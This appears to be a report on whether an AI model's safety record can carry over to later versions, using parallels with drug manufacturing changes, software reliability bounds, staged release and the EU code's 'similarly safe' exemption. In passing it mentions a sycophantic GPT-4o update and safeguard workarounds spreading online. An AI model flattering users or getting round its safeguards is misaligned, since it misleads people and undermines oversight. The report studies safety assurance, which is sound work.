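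The guarantee is attractive because it applies to any training data or method. But the new version only has to meet the requirement, and may otherwise behave differently from the old one. The worst-case calculation also becomes more pessimistic as a network gets deeper and wider. In a large model, the permitted ranges for the early layers can shrink until those layers are effectively frozen, leaving little room for a useful update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers, on the final layer of a larger one, and on classifiers of hate speech and product reviews. To apply it to a requirement such as "does not encourage a delusional user", developers would first have to express the requirement as a number that a program can calculate from the model's output.

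## How much of the old version's record the new version inherits

Under Q5E, a drug keeps its whole clinical record if the manufacturer shows that the new version is comparable to the old one. Software engineers often follow a stricter rule. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They object that a small change rarely ruins a system, so the old record is still relevant afterwards, though less so. It is hard to work out how much relevance the record loses.

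An AI developer has the same problem, because the tests in the previous section can give it some confidence that two versions behave alike, but never certainty. How much of the old record the new version inherits depends on that confidence.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose people have used the old version n times without a particular harm. If the true rate of harm per use is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, so 300 million clean uses give a bound of one in 100 million. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the developer believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

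The bound assumes that somebody would have noticed every harm. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) states this condition for software tests, where a checker can often see at once whether the program failed. Chatbot users detect failures much less reliably. If they notice and report only one harm in 100, the bound rises from one in 100 million to one in a million. Developers rarely know what share of harms users notice and report, although they could estimate it by closely following a random sample of users.

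Future use also has to resemble past use. If children accounted for 1% of the 300 million uses, the record contains only 3 million uses by children, and the bound for them is one in a million. A school that adopted the chatbot should rely on that figure.

Finally, the uses have to be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assuming independence can make the results extremely optimistic, because failures may cluster. In their model, each failure is followed by another with a set probability. If that probability is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the bound becomes roughly 30/n. An AI model's failures could cluster if a trick for getting round its safeguards spread through an online forum, and even a very long record from before the trick appeared would show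 none of those failures.

### One per cent doubt

Suppose the developer accepts the bound of one in 100 million for the old version and is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. Suppose also that if the new version is worse, it causes the harm once in 10,000 uses. Its expected rate of harm is then at least 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million, which is 100 times the inherited bound.

If people use the model 100 million times a day, the expected number of harms is about 100 a day. That average combines a 99% chance of about one harm a day or fewer with a 1% chance of about 10,000 a day.

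A longer record would barely lower the expected rate for the new version. With 30 billion clean uses, the inherited bound would be one in 10 billion, but the expected rate would still be about one in a million. To reduce the part of that rate that comes from doubt about the new version to one in 100 million, the developer would have to be 99.99% sure that the new version is no worse. The equivalence tests described earlier cannot provide that confidence, since they typically allow a 5% risk of error and use margins many thousands of times wider than one in 100 million.

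Bishop and colleagues give a general formula. If someone thinks there is a probability x that a system's failure rate is above y, the expected rate could be as high as x + y − xy, because in the worst case a system that exceeds y fails every time. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its designers wanted the reactor's shutdown software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators accepted a figure of once in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that a claim ten times weaker was safe to treat as certain. By the formula, the weaker claim is justified only for someone at least 99.91% confident in the stronger one.

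A little direct evidence can greatly reduce the worst-case expected failure rate. If assessors are 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands, that rate is about one in 95 before any testing. It falls to about one in 1,750 after only 50 demands without a failure, because a system that nearly always fails would have failed during those tests.

### Replacing one program with another

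Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this reasoning to an old program and a replacement that people believe to be better. In the simplest useful version of their model, an assessor supplies three numbers:

- p, an upper bound on the old program's failure rate
- a, the doubt that the old program meets this bound
- c, the confidence that the new program is no worse than the old one

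A conventional Bayesian analysis would also require a probability for every possible pair of failure rates, which hardly anyone could justify. Littlewood and colleagues instead consider every set of probabilities that fits the three numbers and report the worst result, a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

Let D be the total doubt, (1 − c) + a, and assume it is less than 1. After n clean uses of the new program, the highest possible expected failure rate is:

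S = [D × z(1 − z)ⁿ + (1 − D) × p(1 − p)ⁿ] / [D × (1 − z)ⁿ + (1 − D) × (1 − p)ⁿ]

This is a weighted average of two possibilities, that the new program fails at the old bound, p, or that it fails at a worse rate, z. The weights reflect how likely each possibility seemed at first and how likely it was to produce n clean uses. The method chooses the z that makes S largest, which is roughly S + 1/n. The worst case is therefore a program just good enough to have a fair chance of passing the tests so far.

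The table gives results for an old program with a bound of one failure in 1,000 (0.1%) and 1% doubt about that bound.

| Clean uses of the new program | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Confidence in the replacement matters most at the start, and new evidence soon makes up for a lack of it. But no amount of failure-free use brings the result below 0.1%, because a new program that is "no worse" than the old one could be exactly as bad, and the old one's failure rate could be exactly at its 0.1% bound.

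An assessor can avoid this limit by specifying more about the old program. Littlewood and colleagues consider an old program whose possible failure rates average about one in 1,000 but may be much lower. After 100,000 clean uses of the replacement, its worst-case expected failure rate is 13.5 per 100,000 if the assessor is 90% sure that it is no worse than the old program, and 3.9 per 100,000 if the assessor is 99% sure. These figures also have lower limits, of about 10.5 and 1.0 per 100,000.

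The limit disappears if there is a good enough chance that the old program never fails. That may be plausible for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but not for a general-purpose AI model, which is known to make mistakes.

The paper also warns against a seemingly cautious shortcut, in which an assessor who is certain that the new program is better starts with the old program's range of likely failure rates and updates it using the new program's tests. In one of the paper's examples, this would give an expected rate of about 0.9 failures per 100,000 uses after 100,000 failure-free uses, but the worst case is 2.6. The shortcut is too optimistic because the improvement may have turned a bad program, which testing would have exposed quickly, into a mediocre one that can survive many more tests.

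### The old record and new uses compared

Nobody appears to have applied this model to successive versions of a general-purpose AI model, but the formula is easy to apply to the example above. The next table gives the worst-case expected number of harms per 100 million uses. It assumes that the old version meets its bound, so the only doubt is the 1% chance that the new version is worse.

| Clean uses of the new version | Old record of 300 million uses | Old record of 30 billion uses |
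|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 371 | 370 |
| 10,000 | 38 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 million | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The expected rate in the first row is so high because the method allows for the possibility that the new version causes harm on every use, which the developer's tests would already have ruled out. Up to 10,000 new uses, making the old record 100 times longer barely changes the expected rate, while ten times as many new uses cut it to about a tenth.

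Inheriting even part of the old record greatly reduces the number of clean uses the new version needs. After about 370,000 clean uses, doubt about whether the old record applies adds only one harm per 100 million uses to the worst-case expected rate. Without the old record, the developer would need 300 million clean uses to establish a 95% bound of one harm per 100 million. The comparison is rough because an expected rate is not a 95% bound.

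But this depends on justifying the 99%. With 10% doubt instead of 1%, the developer would need roughly ten times as many new uses. It also depends on noticing any harm in the new uses, and some harms are much harder to notice than others.

### When a longer record makes things worse

Salako and colleagues found that a longer clean record for the old system can reduce confidence in the new one. In one of their analyses, an assessor wants to be 95% confident that a driverless car causes a fatal accident less than once in 100 million miles. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets a stricter target of one in 10 billion miles. Without evidence from an earlier version, the assessor needs 75.5 million miles without a fatal accident to reach 95% confidence.

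Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a new version is no worse than the old one. As the old version's clean record grows, confidence in the new version rises at first. In the cases examined, it peaks when the old record reaches about 460–530 million miles, then falls.

This is because the assessor has not said when the 5% of bad replacements occur. They might occur mainly when the old version was exceptionally good and therefore hard to match. Each additional clean mile makes it more likely that the old version was exceptional and so, in the worst case, that this replacement is a bad one. Salako and colleagues acknowledge that few people would hold such a belief, but the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule it out.

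Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect with a stronger assumption, that the probability of the new version being no worse than the old one doesn't depend on how good the old one was. A longer old record then always helps, but if that probability is 95%, even an unlimited old record cannot guarantee more than 95% confidence that the new version meets its target. With the targets from the driving example, the new version would have to drive about 167 million clean miles to raise this confidence to 99%.

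The stronger assumption is reasonable for a change that can only remove failures, such as adding an independent safety monitor. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a filter that can block an answer but not alter it. The filter cannot create a dangerous answer, though it can withhold an answer that a patient needs. Retraining, however, can introduce failures that the old version never had. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also point out that a change meant to improve a vehicle's performance need not make it safer. Most new AI models are likewise meant to improve performance.

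*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence counts after conditions change. Its example is a driverless car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. With that confidence, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 clean summer ones, and the benefit then levels off. The car itself does not change, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

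### Learning from earlier updates

A developer can gain confidence in an update by comparing the two versions or by checking how similar updates turned out. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues model a company that has built several similar products by the same process in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018). They ask what the products' clean records show about how often the process produces software that never fails.

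In their simplest example, the assessor starts with 5% doubt that the process produces such software at least 90% of the time.

| Earlier products | Clean tests of each | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.05% |
| 10 | 1 million | 2.05% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

A hundred times more testing of the same ten products barely reduces the doubt, while adding 40 more products reduces it greatly. Zhao and colleagues say the example is too simple to be realistic, but the reason for the result applies more widely. Even the most thorough testing of ten products covers only ten examples of what the process can do.

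The same 3/n rule can be applied to updates. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its updates make a model more dangerous, a developer would need about 300 similar updates, none of which had done so. The 404 manufacturing changes to antibodies in EMA's reports would be enough if none had caused harm and any harm would have been noticed. An AI developer that releases a few major versions a year would take many decades to reach 300. It could reach 300 sooner by counting small changes of one kind, such as moves to new chips, but those would provide little evidence about new post-training.

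A good record can also mislead when the product moves to a different use. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the guidance equipment from the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, believing that conditions there would be no more demanding. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996. An older AI model's record could mislead in the same way when users give a more capable version new kinds of work.

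### Shadow running

Drug makers settle remaining doubts with a bridging study. The closest equivalent for an AI model is probably shadow running, in which both versions answer real users' questions but the users see only the old version's answers. The developer grades the new version's answers afterwards.

Shadow testing is similar to replaying stored conversations, but it uses current traffic and the model can look things up in the same live systems. It is also a safe way to find serious faults early. If the new version gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 uses, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example in 30,000 shadow uses, provided the grader recognises it. The earlier example assumed a 1% chance that the new version was this faulty. After about 46,000 clean shadow uses, that possibility would add one in 100 million to the estimated chance of dangerous advice per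 use.

A developer with 100 million uses a day could collect 300 million shadow answers in three days if it computed every answer twice. It might then not need the old version's record at all for harms that a grader can recognise in the text, such as a lethal dose. As in the equivalence tests, though, people would have to sort the real harms from the grader's false alarms.

Like replay, shadow running is much less informative about long conversations, because the old version's answers have shaped them, and about tasks with many steps, because the developer has to block or simulate the new version's actions.

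Testing the new version without showing patients its answers also cannot reveal harms that depend on how people react, such as misunderstanding an answer, acting on it or becoming attached to the model. The old record is often most valuable for these harms, because it is the only evidence that includes real people's reactions.

### Staged release

To observe reactions, the developer has to let some people use the new version. A staged release starts with a small share of users and expands if no serious problem appears.

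Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe how confidence in an aircraft's safety can build in stages. A successful type of airliner may make 100 million flights or more, but flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. The tests cannot justify confidence in all those flights, but they only need to justify confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass safely, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for driverless cars, called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of a release to a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a set period.

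An AI developer could set the size of each stage using the 3/n bound. After 30,000 uses without harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is one in 10,000. If the next stage adds another 30,000 uses, the developer should expect at most about three harms at that rate. Doubling the total at every stage would take about 13 stages to reach 300 million uses. Increasing it tenfold would take only four stages, but each could cause about 27 harms at the upper bound.

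This works only if the developer notices harms before it expands the release. Suppose it gives a version that causes harm once in 10,000 uses to 0.1% of its users for a day, which produces 100,000 uses and about ten harms. If users report every harm, the developer will almost certainly notice. If they report one in 100, the developer has a 90% chance of receiving no reports. It would need 3 million uses for a 95% chance of at least one report, and the version would cause about 300 harms in that many uses.

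Reports are even less useful for common problems that have many causes. For these, the developer can instead randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare what happens to them, as in a drug trial. The developer would need a way to learn what happened to each user, and about 220,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in some bad outcome from 1% to 1.1%. Counting how many users like the new version doesn't replace this comparison, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

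Some harms take time to appear, however many people use the model. If emotional dependence develops over three months, a one-week stage will miss it even with 100 million users. The developer could keep the first group on the new version for three months before expanding, which would delay the release, or expand sooner and accept that most users will receive the model before the evidence is available. Four three-month stages would take a year, and the developer may well have a newer version by then.

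Other harms depend on how many people use the model. Criminals have little reason to study a model that only 0.1% of users can reach, so a small release may reveal few of the ways to misuse it. If a model recommends the same insecure code to everyone, an attacker gains much more from exploiting the flaw once millions of programs contain it.

For slow harms and harms of scale, the new version has almost no relevant clean uses on the day of its full release, even if millions of people have already tried it. The developer can use the old record for these harms only to the extent that it has other reasons to believe the two versions are alike.

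## Drift over a series of accepted updates

A developer that updates its model every few months will want to carry safety evidence across many versions, but each version can be similar enough to the previous one even if the latest is not similar enough to the first. If a test allows each version's miss rate for emergencies to be up to one percentage point higher than the previous version's, ten updates can raise the rate from 1% to nearly 11% even though every update passes.

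Doubt also accumulates with each update. A developer that is 99% sure each update left the model no worse, and whose errors are independent, can be only about 90% sure that none of ten updates made it worse. The doubt is then about ten times as large, and by the reasoning in the previous section, offsetting it takes roughly ten times as many clean uses.

Changes in random directions partly cancel out. If ten updates each moved a failure rate by half a percentage point, up or down at random, the total shift would typically be about 1.6 points, compared with 5 points if all ten moved it the same way. Shifts in one direction are likely when the developer has a steady motive, such as cutting running costs or pleasing users.

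### Drift in drugs

Q5E tells manufacturers to review historical data for "drift" in quality attributes after a single change or a series of them, and to confirm that the changes over time have not harmed safety or efficacy. It also suggests measuring drift from a full characterisation of the material used in the pivotal trials. The clinical evidence is about that material, so a drug that now differs from it needs an explanation even if the latest change was tiny. The guideline sets no numerical limit on total drift.

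The same difficulty arises when manufacturers compare drug exposure. *The transitivity of bioequivalence testing* (1996) considers chains of such comparisons, each with the usual limits of 80–125%. In principle, six steps at the lower limit would leave a drug with 26% of the original's exposure. The paper finds that when the true differences are small or absent, one can be fairly confident that the third and fourth formulations in a chain match the first, but not that the seventh does.

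It also finds that chains become less reliable as the individual studies gain statistical power. This is probably because a product rarely passes a small study unless it is nearly identical to its comparator, while a product that is truly 10% weaker can pass a large one. An AI developer with millions of test conversations is in a similar position to someone running a large study, since it can show very precisely that each update is only slightly worse.

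Drug researchers call the same problem "bio-creep" in non-inferiority trials. A slightly worse treatment passes, becomes the standard, and is then the comparator for the next treatment. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard.

The paper also explains how poor trials speed up the decline. If 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly passing a treatment can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. An insensitive grader would have a similar effect in AI. If it misses half of all failures, a true increase of 1.5 points in the failure rate is measured as 0.75 and can pass with a margin of one point.

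Researchers disagree about how common bio-creep is. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 real trials. For each trial, they estimated the probability that a treatment that passed was worse than the standard. The median was 56%, assuming that 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse than the standard. If only half are, the average is 36%.

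*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) reports more reassuring results from simulations of a placebo-controlled trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials. Each new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's estimated advantage over placebo. Bio-creep was rare unless a drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. In one such case, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell from 95% to 45% over the series, so the earlier trials overstated the comparator's current effect.

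Their definition of bio-creep, though, covers only the acceptance of a drug that is ineffective or harmful, so a series of drugs could lose much of the original benefit without meeting it. A much smaller decline would matter for a chatbot that handles emergencies.

### Approving one medical algorithm after another

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) is the closest study of this problem for software. It responds to an early FDA proposal to let manufacturers update such software under a plan agreed in advance. The researchers treat each proposed update as a hypothesis to test, and ask which automatic approval rule would keep a long series of updates safe.

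They draw a parallel with drugs, where FDA uses bridging studies to stop manufacturers from making changes that bring in money without helping patients. They cite ICH E5, which covers whether foreign trial results apply to a new population, rather than Q5E, so they come close to the parallel with manufacturing changes but do not make it.

The rule for an acceptable update applies to software that sorts patients into those with and without a disease. It uses sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The new version must be better on at least one measure and must not be worse on the other by more than a set margin.

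Suppose the margin is 5 points and the first version has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. An update with 76% sensitivity and 81% specificity is acceptable. A second update with 77% on both is then acceptable too, because its sensitivity is higher than the first update's and its specificity is only 4 points lower. But the second update would fail if compared with the original version, because it is better on neither measure.

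Feng and colleagues compare several approval policies:

- Blind approves everything.
- Fixed keeps the first version forever.
- Reset tests each update against the latest approved version.
- Baseline tests each update against the first version.
- BAC and BABR test each update against every version approved so far, and also limit how often errors occur over time.

The bad approval count (BAC) is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent time window. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. The policy sets an error budget. Each new update uses part of it, and that part becomes available again once the update has left the window. The policy compares each update with the approved versions, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure, so it can use the same error level for every comparison in the sequence.

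BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", is more lenient towards a developer that makes real progress. A version becomes a "benchmark" if it is shown to be better than the previous benchmark. The policy limits the ratio of the expected number of bad approvals to one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, and limits mistaken benchmarks in the same way. Dividing by the number of approvals instead would let a developer inflate the denominator by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

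The researchers simulated these policies with a margin of 5 points, a window of 15 periods and an error limit of 0.2. The table gives the specificity of the version in use at the end. BABR's results were nearly the same as BAC's.

| Updates proposed | Fixed | Reset | Baseline | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually worse | 78.7% | 71.9% | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Better at first, then alternately worse and better | 69.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 79.9% |
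| Retrained on a growing set of data | 68.8% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.4% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the worse measure alternating from one proposal to the next. Reset approved about nine of these updates, and both measures ended about 7 points lower. BAC approved only about one.

The second simulation shows the weakness of comparing only with the first version. That version was poor, so after the software had improved, Baseline let it decline a long way again before any update failed. Reset did well because each improvement raised the standard for the next update. Either rule alone would protect a developer against only one of the two kinds of decline.

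Caution also makes users wait longer for better versions. In another simulation, where every proposal was 4 points better on both measures, specificity averaged 79% over the whole run under Blind, 77% under Reset and 75% under BAC.

These guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same. In a further test, the population changed in a way that kept reversing the versions' ranking. BAC approved updates that looked better at the time and ended with a specificity of 63%, compared with 77% for the first version. Averaged over the run, specificity was 69% with BAC and 71% with the first version.

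They also assume that someone can establish the right answer for each patient. This can be hard, as with the paper's example of a blood test for cancer. The right answer there is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months, and the test result may affect whether the doctor looks for it. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a slow harm such as emotional dependence, which has no agreed test and may appear after several more updates.

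### Changing patients and reused tests

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, drops the assumption that the population stays constant. The method runs several approval strategies, some quick and some cautious, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. It can also decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. If the population changes no faster than an assumed limit, the average loss stays below the penalty for always declining plus a margin.

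Feng tried this on intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019, using software that predicted which patients would die in hospital. When the first model was left unchanged, its loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. With updates approved by the new method, the average loss was about 0.08. A health chatbot could decline to answer by passing the question to a nurse. But the method still needs a steady supply of recent cases with correct answers, and it limits only the average loss, so performance can be poor for a month even when the yearly average is good.

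New test cases are expensive, so a developer will be tempted to reuse the same ones for every update. Even if the developer never trains on them, it learns something each time a version passes or fails, and later versions may end up fitted to those cases. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which several FDA scientists co-wrote, offers a way to reuse a test set safely. Under its method, the developer learns only whether each update passed. If the developer proposes ten updates in sequence, and each pass or fail leads to a different next proposal, there are 1,023 tests it might run.

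The simplest precaution is to divide the allowed error equally among all the tests. An overall limit of 5% would leave about 0.005% for each test, and a non-inferiority test would need roughly three times as many cases as usual. The paper's method eases this requirement by passing an approved update's share of the error on to later tests and by accounting for the tendency of successive versions to be alike. In the paper's experiments, the method approved substantially more good updates while still controlling the error rate.

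### Limits on total drift

A long series needs an error budget of this kind. If ten unacceptable updates each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. But the budget limits only wrong decisions. If the margin is one point and each update is truly 0.9 points worse than the last, every approval is correct, yet the model is 9 points worse after ten updates.

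To limit the total drift, the developer has to compare each new version with a fixed reference. The makers of the omalizumab biosimilar did this by testing the new product against Xolair as well as their own old product. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, similarly recommends tying margins at least partly to the original placebo-controlled trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes another option for finding the shortest effective course of a treatment, which is to test all the candidates in a single trial. AI developers can easily test all their versions together as long as they keep every version's weights.

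Using a fixed reference can also require far fewer cases than setting a smaller margin for each update. Suppose clinicians will accept a total rise of 0.2 percentage points in a miss rate of 1%. If the versions perform alike, comparing each new one with the original takes about 42,000 cases per version. If the developer instead divided the 0.2 points equally among ten updates and compared each with its predecessor, each margin would be a tenth as wide, and each comparison would need 100 times as many cases, or about 4.2 million per version.

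The reference should be the version that most of the record comes from, which may not be the first. If version 1 had a million users for a month and version 4 had 500 million for a year, most of the evidence comes from version 4. A developer could compare each new version with versions 1 and 4, and with the best-performing version so far, to avoid the decline that Baseline allowed.

A developer can also add up the limits from successive comparisons. Usama and Qadir do this for declared change envelopes, the regions where a developer says beforehand that an update will act. If the latest version decides a case differently from the original, at least one update must have changed that decision. The share of traffic that falls outside all the declared regions and has a changed decision is therefore at most the sum of the shares that each update changed outside its own region.

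Each of those shares is an estimate that could be wrong, so the method divides the allowed risk of error among the updates in shrinking portions. With an overall limit of 5%, the first update gets about 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%. The portions never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow.

The test used four updates in a row, on medicine, law, the filing of news stories and a set of altered facts. "Anchored" updates are trained with a penalty for departing from the old version's answers.

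| Decisions changed outside all four regions | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates, measured | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Anchored updates, measured | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Anchored updates, limit from adding up four certificates | 12.0% | 17.6% |
| Anchored updates, limit from one direct comparison with the original | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Anchoring worked well over the series, and drift stayed at or below 4.1% when Qwen received the updates in another order. But adding the certificates' limits together gives combined limits two to three times as high as those from a direct comparison. Each certificate includes its own allowance for chance, and the sum counts a decision twice if two updates change it, even if the second restores the original answer. If each update may change up to 5% of decisions, the combined limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer restricts drift.

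The guarantee also covers less traffic as the declared regions accumulate. The four regions in this test made up about 41% of the traffic, and the combined limit does not cover changes there. All four updates were tested on the same questions, which is valid only because the researchers did not use the results to choose which version to build on. A developer that releases whichever version passes would need fresh traffic each time or much stricter tests.

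Adding up certificates is therefore mainly useful when a direct comparison is impossible. A developer could also use the running sum as an alarm, setting a limit in advance and no longer carrying earlier safety evidence forward once the sum reaches it.

A full reassessment should then follow. Feng and colleagues concluded that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that achieving both may require approval that is not fully automatic. Experts could, for example, carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. For the health chatbot, clinicians would rank the attributes again, write new cases and review what had happened to users. They would also have to compare the current version with the original or with a fixed safety limit. If they accepted the current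 version as the new reference, drift would start again from a lower point.

If a new pretraining run counts as a new product, as the ladder of changes suggests, many series of updates that inherit safety evidence would end before their first two-year reassessment. The risk of drift is then greatest in the frequent small updates between major releases, which developers are least likely to examine closely.

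### When the reference becomes outdated

One objection to a fixed reference is that the world and the model both change. A health chatbot's first version may recommend a drug that doctors have since stopped using, so a new version that matches it would give bad advice. If the first version could not book appointments or read scans, it also provides no standard for judging later versions on those tasks.

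The objection holds in such cases, but the developer should respond by adding references, not by always comparing with the latest version. When the chatbot begins to book appointments, the first version that does so can become the reference for booking, with a record that starts on that day. When medical guidance changes, the developer can take the affected questions out of the comparison and collect new evidence on them. For missed emergencies, the original version remains a useful standard, because patients still need urgent help for the same symptoms.

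Comparing each new version with the original works less well as exceptions accumulate. Once most of what people do with a model is new, its agreement with the original on the remaining uses is weak evidence that it is safe, and the original's safety record should no longer carry over.

A reference model's performance can also decline even if the model stays the same. In Feng's other experiment, a model was trained on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict star ratings, and was not updated afterward. By 2018, its average error had risen from 0.85 to 1.15 stars, presumably because people had begun to write about different things. The developer should therefore test both versions on current questions, but a new version that only matches the old one on them may still be less safe than the old one was when it was new.

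### When nobody can run the old version

That comparison is possible only while the developer can still run the old version. The developer may delete the weights, or keep them but lose the software and hardware needed to serve them.

Drug makers can fall back on the recorded characterisation of the trial material, which is one reason to make it thorough. The closest equivalent for AI is an archive of saved answers, like the one suggested earlier for businesses that rent a model. The archive should hold several answers to each question, to show how much they varied by chance, along with the exact settings and system prompt.

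Such an archive also goes out of date. Nobody can replay current conversations through the old version, so the comparison gradually comes to reflect how people used the model in the past. Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations suggest that a series of comparisons is most likely to go wrong when the comparison data are outdated in this way.

The developer can partly make up for this by keeping an intermediate version running. Suppose it showed, before retiring version 1, that version 5's miss rate was at most one point higher than version 1's. If it later shows that version 9's is at most one point higher than version 5's, the total rise is at most two points, provided the mix of users has not changed. This takes two comparisons instead of eight. But the developer has to choose the intermediate version and compare it with version 1 before retiring version 1.

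## Existing rules and developer practice that rely on an earlier model

The EU already lets developers of the most advanced AI models skip some safety work if a new model compares well enough with an earlier one. This exemption is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines it in an appendix on "similarly safe or safer models". The exemption appears to be the closest existing rule to a comparability exercise for AI, although the chapter does not refer to Q5E.

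The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Commission page, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. As of September 2026, the page mentioned no amendment. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will review the code at least every two years, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so the first review is due by July 2027.

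The chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Every signatory must assess four of them: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A provider compares its models one risk at a time, so a model could count as similarly safe for weapons but not for cyberattacks. A health chatbot's failure to recognize emergencies would mostly fall outside the chapter.

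### The reference model and the three tests

To serve as a "safe reference model" for a given risk, the earlier model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report on it.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a provider's own models.
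- The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference:

- The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially raise the risk.
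- The provider knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The provider must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference.

The Future of Life Institute's web copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, words two of the tests differently. Its benchmark requirement is stricter, because the benchmarks must measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. But its list of relevant differences omits the model's architecture and its "affordances", which include the tools and computing power it can use. Omitting affordances would matter for an update that gave a model access to a laboratory's ordering system without changing its abilities.

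### What the provider can skip

| Duty | If the model is similarly safe |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model before release | Lifted for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Lifted for that risk |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months, for the provider's most capable models | Lifted if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
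| Publish a summary of the report | Lifted |

The provider still has to identify the model's risks, run its own evaluations, apply safeguards and report serious incidents. It also has to justify its use of the exemption in a report to the AI Office. The provider itself judges whether the model is comparably safe, and it does not need the AI Office to agree before release. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) therefore goes too far in summarising the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe".

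The exemption from giving outsiders access after release is the hardest to defend, given the history of biologic drugs. Samsung Bioepis, a competitor of Roche, reported the change in Herceptin after buying and testing vials, which it could do without Roche's permission. Outside researchers can still test a public AI model through its ordinary interface, but they normally cannot see its hidden reasoning or use a version without safeguards. A model that had no outside evaluation before release arguably needs more outside scrutiny afterwards.

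### Beside Q5E

| | Q5E | The EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind the reference | Clinical and other data on the old product | A full risk assessment, or a release before July 2025 |
| Who made the reference | The same manufacturer | Usually the same provider, but it could be another company |
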